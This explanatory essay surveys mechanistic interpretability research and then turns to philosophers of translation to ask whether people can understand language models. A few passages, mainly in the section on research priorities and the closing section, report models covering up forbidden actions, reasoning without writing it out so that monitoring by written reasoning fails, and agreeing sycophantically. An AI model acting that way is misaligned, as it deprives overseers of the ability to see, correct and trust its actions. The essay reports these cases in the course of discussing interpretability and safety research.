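Nanda and colleagues had left one part of the network unexplained. They knew which waves entered and left the feed-forward step, but not how its neurons turned the incoming waves into the outgoing ones. People can easily miss gaps like this if they judge an explanation only by whether it sounds convincing.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test of understanding. Anyone can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of the cases, just as a person who knows that a sum doesn't depend on the order of its numbers can check half as many pairs. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the true one.

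Researchers used an explanation of how small transformers work to prove minimum accuracies for 151 of them, each of which picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs took about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation took about 34 million operations and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that used all of it took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

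The guarantee got weaker because no explanation fits a trained network perfectly. Each part has small irregularities, and a proof that doesn't show how they combine has to assume the worst combination. In practice they mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason for this cancellation, in which case even a correct explanation of the network would score poorly.

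Yip and colleagues ran into this problem when they filled the gap in the account of modular addition. In the pizza networks they studied, the feed-forward step estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each neuron. When they ran one network on every input, the estimates were off by only 3% to 5%. Without going through the inputs, they could prove only that the error stayed below a limit of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A limit under 100% means that the explanation has captured something, but the gap between the limit and the measured error shows that they don't fully understand how the errors of the rectangles cancel.

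Proofs can also help settle disputes. Two teams had published different explanations of how certain networks work out the result of one rearrangement of a set of objects followed by another. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found structure that both teams had missed, and their own explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. For 45% of the networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because proofs can be used to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. Writing such a proof for a language model would begin with deciding what counts as a right answer.

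### Small networks that nobody has explained

The modular addition network doesn't show that people can explain a system with general abilities, because its task can be defined in one sentence and the researchers knew the right answer to every input. Nobody can define what a language model does that briefly, and much of what it has learned may be as hard to compress as the facts about balloons that Lillicrap and Kording mention. Nanda and colleagues point out that their analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use more circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation).

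Researchers have been unable to fully explain even some much smaller networks. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC counts an explanation as complete only if someone can use it to work out a network's accuracy from its structure, without relying on too many unexplained coincidences. One network with 10 weights finds the smaller of two numbers. ARC's researchers calculated from the weights that it should make about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. The largest network they thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights.

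They could not fully explain a network of 432 weights that finds the second-largest of ten numbers. They worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own design. So people can know how to do a task better than a network does without being able to explain how the network does it.

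The modular addition network has about 500 times as many weights as this one, but it was easier to explain because its neurons fall into a few groups that all work in the same way. Most of the neurons that ARC could not explain have dense connections to the others. ARC's standard is also stricter than that of Nanda and colleagues, and it isn't clear that their explanation would meet it. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if anyone could estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its structure as efficiently as by testing it on random inputs.

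## Large language models: how much of the inside can be read

ARC's networks are tiny compared with Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model with about 32 billion weights that anyone can download. Nobody has come close to explaining such a model to ARC's standard. Researchers instead look for parts they can name, then for the connections between them. Until recently, most of them thought single neurons were the wrong parts to start from.

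### Neurons that seemed to have several jobs

Much of the early work in mechanistic interpretability was on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Many neurons in its first layers were easy to read, such as those that respond to curves at a particular angle. But one neuron deeper in the network responded strongly both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, because they seem to have several unrelated meanings. According to the explainer *What are polysemantic neurons*, if the neuron responded to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, then snakes and ferrets should activate it too. But researchers who generated images to activate such neurons reportedly got only cats and cars.

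Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire recalls two attempts to read them in 2023. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, scored the neurons of a very small model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14. The other was a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then tried to predict the neuron's activations in other passages from the explanation alone. By the most generous measure, this worked for about 1.7% of neurons.

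The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated features. A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a language or a city. If every concept needed its own neuron, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* points out, a network with 1,000 neurons could have at most 1,000 concepts.

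Two neurons are enough to show how three features can overlap. Suppose the network represents each feature by a pair of activations:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

These are three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. To read off a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5. The next neuron's fixed curve can turn negative numbers into zero, so only A gets through. If A and B are present together, their readings are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out.

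Overlapping therefore works well for features that seldom occur together, such as cat faces and car fronts in photographs. It also works better in large networks, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. But neither of the two neurons stands for anything by itself. If real networks are like this, we learn almost nothing from a list of what each neuron responds to, because the network could have overlapped its features in many other ways.

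### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find the features behind the neurons. They run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vector of activations, x, at one point in the model for each token. The autoencoder turns x into a long list of feature strengths and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f_i = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

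x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_n d_n

Here f_i is the strength of feature i. The vector e_i and the number b_i determine when the feature turns on, and d_i is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. (Most versions also add a constant.) Training adjusts all of these to make the following sum as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + … + f_n)

The first term is the error in reconstructing x. The second is a penalty for using features, weighted by λ. The autoencoder has far more features than x has numbers, but the penalty makes it use only a few for each token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. They can test the name by changing the feature's strength and watching what the language model does.

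In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or photographs of it. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The unexplained variation matters more than this figure suggests. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that when they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An episode of the podcast Latent Space discusses why features sometimes detect harmful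 intent or invented facts less well than simple classifiers trained on the raw activations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders are also among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

### One answer traced from prompt to output

A list of features does not show how they work together. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to follow a computation from one feature to the next, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

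The researchers first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder. Instead of rebuilding a vector, it takes the input of a feed-forward step and predicts the output, using 30 million features across the whole model. They then ran a prompt through a copy of the model with the transcoder in place of the feed-forward steps. Wherever the transcoder's output was wrong, they added the missing amount as an "error" term, so that the copy's activations matched the original's exactly on that prompt. They also fixed each attention step's choice of earlier tokens to draw from. The input to any feature t is then a plain sum, in which each earlier feature s contributes

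strength of s × weight of the connection from s to t

The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer, kept only the largest contributions and grouped similar features together. They called the resulting diagram an attribution graph.

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activated a group of features for Texas, although "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The word "capital" activated another group, which made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, the two groups activated features that favour the word "Austin". A direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" also bypassed the Texas features, so the model was using a two-step inference and a shortcut at the same time.

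To test this, the researchers changed the features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", and when they used features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered "Constantinople". A graph that was plausible but wrong would be unlikely to predict these results.

Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were the successes. Even in those, they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The error terms stand for computation that the transcoder missed and nobody has explained. Because the method holds the attention steps fixed, it can't show why the model drew on "Dallas" rather than another word. A person needed a few hours to follow one graph, even for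 a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are only worth using if a network's neurons are unreadable. Cammarata used to believe they were, and he and Chris Olah found some of the evidence. He now thinks they misread it. His essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, argues mainly that researchers can study the neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

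He starts with the cat-and-car neuron. According to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), he re-examined the images that activate it and its connections to other neurons, and concluded that it responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes suppress it. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026) explains why earlier tests might have missed this. The program that generates images to activate a neuron takes shortcuts, and the network had been trained on many images of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron.

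People can find something in common between almost any two things, so a shared shape isn't convincing by itself. The foxes and flames are better evidence because they correspond to the snakes and ferrets in the sleekness test.

Cammarata and Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They took this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and pass this on to both car and dog neurons. Cammarata says he knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature among unrelated neurons and read it back out.

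He also retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret. He made architectural changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn, such as adding residual connections, which give a network a running vector like a transformer's. With the same training data and a model of the same size, 99% to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. In a small version, one neuron might respond to all kinds of cars, while a larger version had separate neurons for many specific cars.

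In the most direct test of superposition, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. The ten neurons responded to broader shapes, not to the jumble of unrelated features expected if networks overlap such features when they run out of room. According to Leiphone, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten earlier detectors, each for a different angle.

This result is weaker than it looks. Overlapping works for features that rarely occur together, as the three arrows show, but curves and loops occur together in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis gives little reason to expect unrelated features to share neurons in that layer. Overlapping should be much more useful in a language model, which has to store a huge number of rare facts. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also found that sparse autoencoders can split some of the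 network's mixed neurons into parts that each come closer to having a single meaning, so untangling seems to help at least sometimes.

### How a neuron acquires related jobs

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends what it responds to in small steps, each building on an earlier one. His example from a language model is a neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image network. A neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might begin responding to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron incoherent, even though each step between them makes sense when followed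 through training.

In many recent language models a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, so Cammarata considers each sign separately and calls it a pole. He and his colleagues estimate from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers don't yet understand 2% to 4%. Models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

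Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool had listed some unrelated functions for this neuron, but on inspection the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". The 90% also can't be compared with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, tools and standards were all different.

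Recursive generalization makes the claim harder to refute, because with enough intermediate steps a researcher could connect almost any two things, such as a cat and a car. A better test is whether a description of the neuron predicts its response to text that wasn't used to write the description.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire ran tests of this kind with AI agents, language models that can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. One agent studied a neuron and described what activates it. A second agent used only this description to write new passages that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. DeepTech reports that in a test of 200 randomly chosen neurons, among the results the researchers could evaluate, 76% of the passages that should activate the neuron did so strongly, as did 11% of those that should not.

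The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts the model had selected, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a description of a single neuron, an AI judge could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It was less accurate at the harder task of telling similar passages apart. In another test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones an AI had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, but only for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

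*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a separate project at Anthropic, supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the running vector. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, though most of these stand for something related to it.

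inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that Goodfire's figure for switched-off neurons comes from a single model. This reply tested 23 open models and counted the neurons each one needs per token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number still went up. The growth in weights below is a rough calculation from the models' advertised sizes.

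| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Growth in weights | Growth in neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 to 27 billion | 100× | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 1.4× |

Hayek's conclusion would hold in practice if explanations had to grow as fast as the networks they explain. In all four families, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model. But that number is already far too large for anyone to take in. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, so a ten-word label for each neuron would add up to nearly three million words per token. Neurons that do similar work could share a label, as in the modular addition network, so a shorter account may exist, but nobody has yet produced one.

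### Ninety per cent and a hundredth of one per cent

The essay drew a lot of attention, some of it hostile. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field.

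Potts's charge is less fair now than it was in October, because November tests by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap show that predictions based on short descriptions of neurons are often correct. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's and Cammarata's numbers could both be about right for the same model, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles that have one main job, while Hilton judges how much of the computation researchers can explain. Similarly, ARC's researchers could label several neurons in their 432-weight network without being able to explain the whole network.

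In the Dallas prompt, knowing only that the neurons for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" are active is not enough to predict what the model will write. It might write "Austin", but it might also wrongly write "Dallas", or say that Texas has had several capitals. To predict which, one has to know how strongly each neuron affects the others and what happens when their effects conflict. Among 286,000 neurons there are about 40 billion pairs, and some effects depend on three or more neurons together. The neurons are also only in the feed-forward steps, so even a perfect label for each one would not explain what determines which information the attention steps bring in from earlier tokens.

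There is no accepted way to measure the share of a model that people understand, so Hilton's figure is a judgement. His standard is also very demanding. By a looser standard, a researcher who knows that the model reached "Austin" through "Texas" understands something real about that answer. But the two numbers differ by a factor of more than 9,000, and interactions account for most of the gap.

### Whether to aim for the whole

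Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to close that gap. In December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that ambitious reverse engineering was no longer their main aim. They now choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and suit their skills, and measure progress by results on those problems.

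Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later. It had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people have mostly monitored models by reading the reasoning they write before answering, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Models have also tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to a particular case, which they can often do without explaining the rest of the model.

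Shone and Dunlap's second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), shows some uses of partial knowledge. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in deliberately altered models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead.

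Goodfire still holds to the larger aim. *On optimism for interpretability* describes the field as working to understand precisely how networks process information and why they produce particular outputs. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in optimism, but there is also a good argument for its goal. A detector built from known examples of deception can miss a kind that nobody has seen, and only a complete account of what the model does could rule that out. ARC's demand for complete explanations has a similar appeal. However, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, doesn't expect one method to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts different tools for the running vector, the feed-forward steps and attention.

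The dispute depends largely on whether the whole network has a short description. If it does, partial methods may stop people from finding it, because a team that has to show results within 18 months won't spend ten years looking. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that most of what such a network has learned is many separate facts, the search could use up effort that safety work needs now. Cammarata's evidence suggests the parts are more readable than most researchers had thought, but it doesn't show that the whole can be described briefly. For models already in use, the partial approach has the better record so far.

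### AI agents as interpreters

Until recently, fully explaining a large language model took too much human labour to be practical. If one attribution graph takes a person three hours, 100,000 graphs would take about 150 years of full-time work. DeepTech reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to examine up to 100,000 graphs. Unlike GPT-4 in 2023, which mostly summarised the examples it was given, these agents can propose an explanation, trace a neuron's connections, look for counterexamples and run new experiments. They can also use the labels already given to some neurons to help work out what neighbouring neurons do.

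Agents make mistakes, and two agents built on the same model may make the same ones. But in Goodfire's tests with newly written passages, the second agent only writes the passage, and the result is whether the neuron fires. A person can check any single label by reading the description and the passage and looking at the result. People can also check a whole collection by sampling. If a researcher tests 200 labels at random and finds 190 correct, then probably between 91% and 98% of all the labels are correct, however many there are. This gives the researcher good reason to trust the collection, but it doesn't mean that anyone understands the model.

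Interactions are harder to check in this way. An agent might explain a model's refusal to answer a question as a chain of effects through 5,000 neurons, and other agents might confirm every link by experiment. People could use the explanation to predict and change the model, but they couldn't follow it, so they would still lack the short explanation they wanted. The long explanation would be a second system for them to rely on, with evidence that it is reliable.

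An agent could also write a summary, though a summary can be easy to follow and still be wrong. The physicist Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen hopes for something similar in physics. He expects computers to find solutions that physicists can't understand, but he thinks that tools, possibly AI tools, could break them into manageable pieces, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

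testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, suggests a simple test for explanations of language models: do they tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does? The situations should be new ones, such as strings of nonsense or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The same test would work for an agent's summary. Give it to a person, show them prompts that the agent has never analysed, and ask what the model will do. If they predict better with the summary than without it, and can say why, they have understood something about the model, even though an AI did all the work of finding it.

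## Whether communication requires knowing how the other mind works

People don't need a theory of the brain to ask a stranger for directions. They traded and argued for thousands of years before anyone knew that brains contain neurons, and neuroscientists still can't fully explain a worm's nervous system. So not knowing how a mind works can't by itself prevent communication with it. The worry about AI must be that people rely on something else when they talk to one another, which a machine may not provide.

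The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that looking directly into people's minds would not show what they meant. He remarked that if God had looked into our minds, he could not have seen there whom we were speaking of. *God, Lions, and Englishwomen* (Schroeder, 2018) illustrates the point with someone who suggests a game of chess to a friend who knows several regional versions of the rules. Nobody can run through all the rules in the few seconds it takes to say "Let's play chess", so the friend could not have found the intended version among the speaker's conscious thoughts. But the speaker can say which version they meant if the friend asks. Similarly, a record of every activation in a language model as it wrote "Let's play chess" might not show which rules it would play by. Researchers would have to run the model further, for instance by asking it.

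### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine asked how much a listener could learn from behaviour alone. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by saying "gavagai?" when other animals appear and noting whether people agree.

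Such tests can rule out "animal" and "white", but they can't rule out every rival translation. Whenever a rabbit is present, so is a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and nobody can point at one without pointing at the other. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as the one a minute ago, since the rabbit would be the same but the stage would not. But to ask that, the linguist has to translate "the same", and the local word might mean "part of the same animal's life as". The answers would fit "rabbit" paired with "the same", and they would fit "rabbit stage" paired with "part of the same animal's life as" equally well. The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman* gives his general conclusion, that many sets of such linked guesses can fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still lead to incompatible translations. Quine held that there is no fact of the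 matter about which set is correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares engineers who study an opaque AI to Quine's linguist. In his example, an image classifier learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it then labeled snowy landscapes "wolf". He concludes that people will only ever have partial interpretations of such systems.

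The example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because anyone can test whether the classifier is detecting wolves or snow by showing it a wolf on grass. No photograph could distinguish rabbits from stages of rabbits, but for the same reason the difference hardly matters in practice. A linguist who translated the word as "rabbit stage" would still look for rabbits in the right places. Ambiguities are dangerous when, as with wolves and snow, two meanings agree in every case anyone has tried but differ in a later one.

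### Solving for belief and meaning together

What people say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a listener who starts from nothing knows neither. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, gives the example of two friends watching a ketch. One of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have a smaller mast towards the stern, but in different positions. The speaker may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The second explanation is more likely if the speaker has good eyesight and a clear view.

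The friends can work this out because they agree about almost everything else. A linguist in the field can't yet check whether the speaker agrees with them that much, so Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who built on Quine's work, proposed that the linguist assume it. The linguist notes which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances, then looks for a translation that makes most of those sentences true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

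Suppose somebody agrees when asked "gavagai?" 95 times when there is a rabbit and five times when there is a cat at dusk. The translation "rabbit, or cat at dusk" would make the speaker right every time. "Rabbit" would make the speaker wrong five times, but it is simpler, and anyone can mistake a cat for a rabbit in poor light. An interpreter using Davidson's method would favour "rabbit", because the interpreter aims for agreement while allowing for simplicity and for mistakes that are easy to explain.

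Davidson wrote that "charity is forced on us," meaning that an interpreter has to assume the speaker is mostly right. If the interpreter assumed that the speaker was wrong about nearly everything, almost any translation would fit, and nothing would show what the mistakes were about. According to *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (Verheggen, 2018), Davidson later held that language and thought are essentially public. He described a triangle in which two people react to the same thing and to each other, and what they are talking about lies where their reactions meet.

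This method requires no knowledge of brains, but it does require that both sides react to the same world, that what the speaker says mostly depends on how that world is, and that the interpreter can recognise the kinds of mistakes the speaker makes.

### Whether a language could be untranslatable

Davidson went on to argue that nobody can make sense of a mind whose concepts are all alien. He was criticizing the idea of a conceptual scheme, a system of basic categories through which a person or culture sees the world. Some thinkers had claimed that schemes can differ so much that translation between them is impossible.

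Davidson first ties schemes to languages, so that people share a scheme if they can translate one another. A completely different scheme would then be a language whose sentences are largely true but which nobody could translate into ours. He then asks what "true" means here. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to produce a statement of this form for every sentence:

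"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

Davidson argues that people have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation. In the sentence "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", for example, the second half translates the German quoted in the first. He concludes that people can't make sense of the idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

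Davidson treats partial failure of translation differently. If an interpreter can translate most of a language, the shared part lets the interpreter say where the rest differs. But no evidence can force the interpreter to attribute those differences to the speakers' concepts rather than their beliefs. Davidson concludes that an interpreter could never have good grounds for saying that other speakers' concepts or beliefs were completely unlike the interpreter's own.

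Davidson considers the objection that a language from Saturn might be translatable into English, and one from Pluto into Saturnian but not into English. He replies that we would have to know that the Saturnian speaker was translating Plutonian. If we thought the speaker had told us so, he argues, we would have to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

This reply is weaker if the Saturnian is more capable than we are. Davidson mentions in a parenthesis that he will neglect "possible asymmetries", cases where translation works in only one direction. If the Saturnian spoke perfect English, was reliable about everything we could check, and used Plutonian textbooks to build machines that we couldn't explain, we would have good evidence that Plutonian is a language and that parts of it have no English translation. Toddlers are in a similar position with adults. A two-year-old cannot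 translate "mortgage", but will one day speak a language that contains the word. Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, objects that Davidson's principle conflicts with explanations of how people learn languages and how languages evolve, although he does not defend incommensurable schemes.

Davidson could answer that these are partial failures against a large shared background, and that learners can extend their language. That is a good answer, but it allows a system more complex than the brain to have many thoughts that people can't yet express, and perhaps some that they never will. His argument is much stronger against the idea that people could talk to a system whose concepts are all alien.

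### The talking lion

Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk we wouldn't be able to understand it." Readers often take this to mean that shared words are useless without a shared form of life, Wittgenstein's term for the activities and reactions in which words have their use. The philosopher Hanjo Glock, for instance, reads it as saying that people could never learn a language of growls and roars because lions live and behave so differently. That claim would conflict with Davidson's view.

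Schroeder thinks Wittgenstein's remark about the lion isn't about language. In an earlier version, Wittgenstein wrote that the lion becomes enigmatic through its behaviour. In another manuscript, he added that we might not understand someone even if they expressed everything within them. For example, a male lion that takes over a pride may kill the previous male's cubs. If he announced this beforehand in good English, people would know exactly what he meant but find him just as strange. Wittgenstein compared this to visiting a country with unfamiliar traditions, where a visitor may master the language and still not understand the people.

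Being able to predict someone's behavior isn't enough to understand them either. Schroeder mentions a Monty Python sketch in which a bed salesman puts a bag over his head whenever anyone says "mattress". His colleagues can predict this, but nobody can see why he does it. Understanding someone can also mean finding their actions reasonable, given their aims. In a more demanding sense, it means being able to imagine doing the same, which requires some shared tastes and moral attitudes.

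On this reading Wittgenstein and Davidson are compatible, because an interpreter could translate every sentence the lion spoke and still find him baffling. Translation alone would be very useful, since a lion could then report a toothache to a zoo vet. But the vet would be unwise to assume that a lion who spoke good English wanted what a human English speaker would want.

### A speaker trained on human text

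Unlike a lion, which has a body and a life among other lions but no words, a language model has a vast supply of human words but no body or life of that kind. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, points out that people evidently understand what models write, however different the machinery is. He argues that this is because the people who wrote the training text could see and touch the world, and so serve as the model's senses. The beliefs behind individual sentences don't survive training, but together they still shape what the model writes. Drawing on Davidson's point about error, Denson adds that a reader can spot a wrong date in a model's biography of Napoleon only because most of the text is recognisably about Napoleon.

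An experiment with the board game Othello supports the idea that a network can learn about things from text alone. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) recounts how researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without describing the board or the rules. The model learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

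A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that when they replaced the pattern for a black piece on a square with the pattern for a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. It had learned to represent the board that the lists were about. But Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, so the result doesn't show that a model's words for grief or democracy mean what people mean by them.

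Philosophers disagree about how a model's words refer to things. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication that lead back to the people who wrote the training text. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that models belong to such chains but holds that their output can still have meaning and be true or false. On both views, a model can produce a true sentence about Paris.

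A further question is whether the model believes the sentence. Interpretationists, of whom Davidson and the American philosopher Daniel Dennett are the best known, hold roughly that a system has beliefs and desires if these explain its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's view that any system whose behaviour people can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to models that use new names to refer to things. They find this behaviour easier to explain by beliefs and intentions than by the details of the program, and count this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein, more cautiously, find strong evidence that models represent the world, but not yet enough evidence that their outputs are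 stable enough for the models to count as pursuing goals.

### Why fluent agreement is weaker evidence

The principle of charity works between people because what someone accepts as true usually depends on what is in front of them. A model's answers also depend on what its training rewarded. After training a model to predict text, developers typically have people or other AI systems rate its answers, then adjust it to produce more answers like those rated highly. Chalmers notes that this may reward truth, but only imperfectly.

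Suppose Quine's linguist gave people a coin whenever they agreed with him. They would soon say yes to "gavagai?" whenever he looked hopeful. Every translation he tried would seem to be confirmed, but the answers would reflect his own expectations more than any facts about rabbits. Similarly, a model might call a ketch a yawl because the user just did. Its agreement would then be no evidence that it uses the word as the user does, or that it has any view about the boat.

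*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives two reasons why it can be harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals. A change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A user can partly allow for this by asking the same question in separate conversations and hinting at opposite answers. If the model's answers follow the hints, it probably has no stable belief on the matter.

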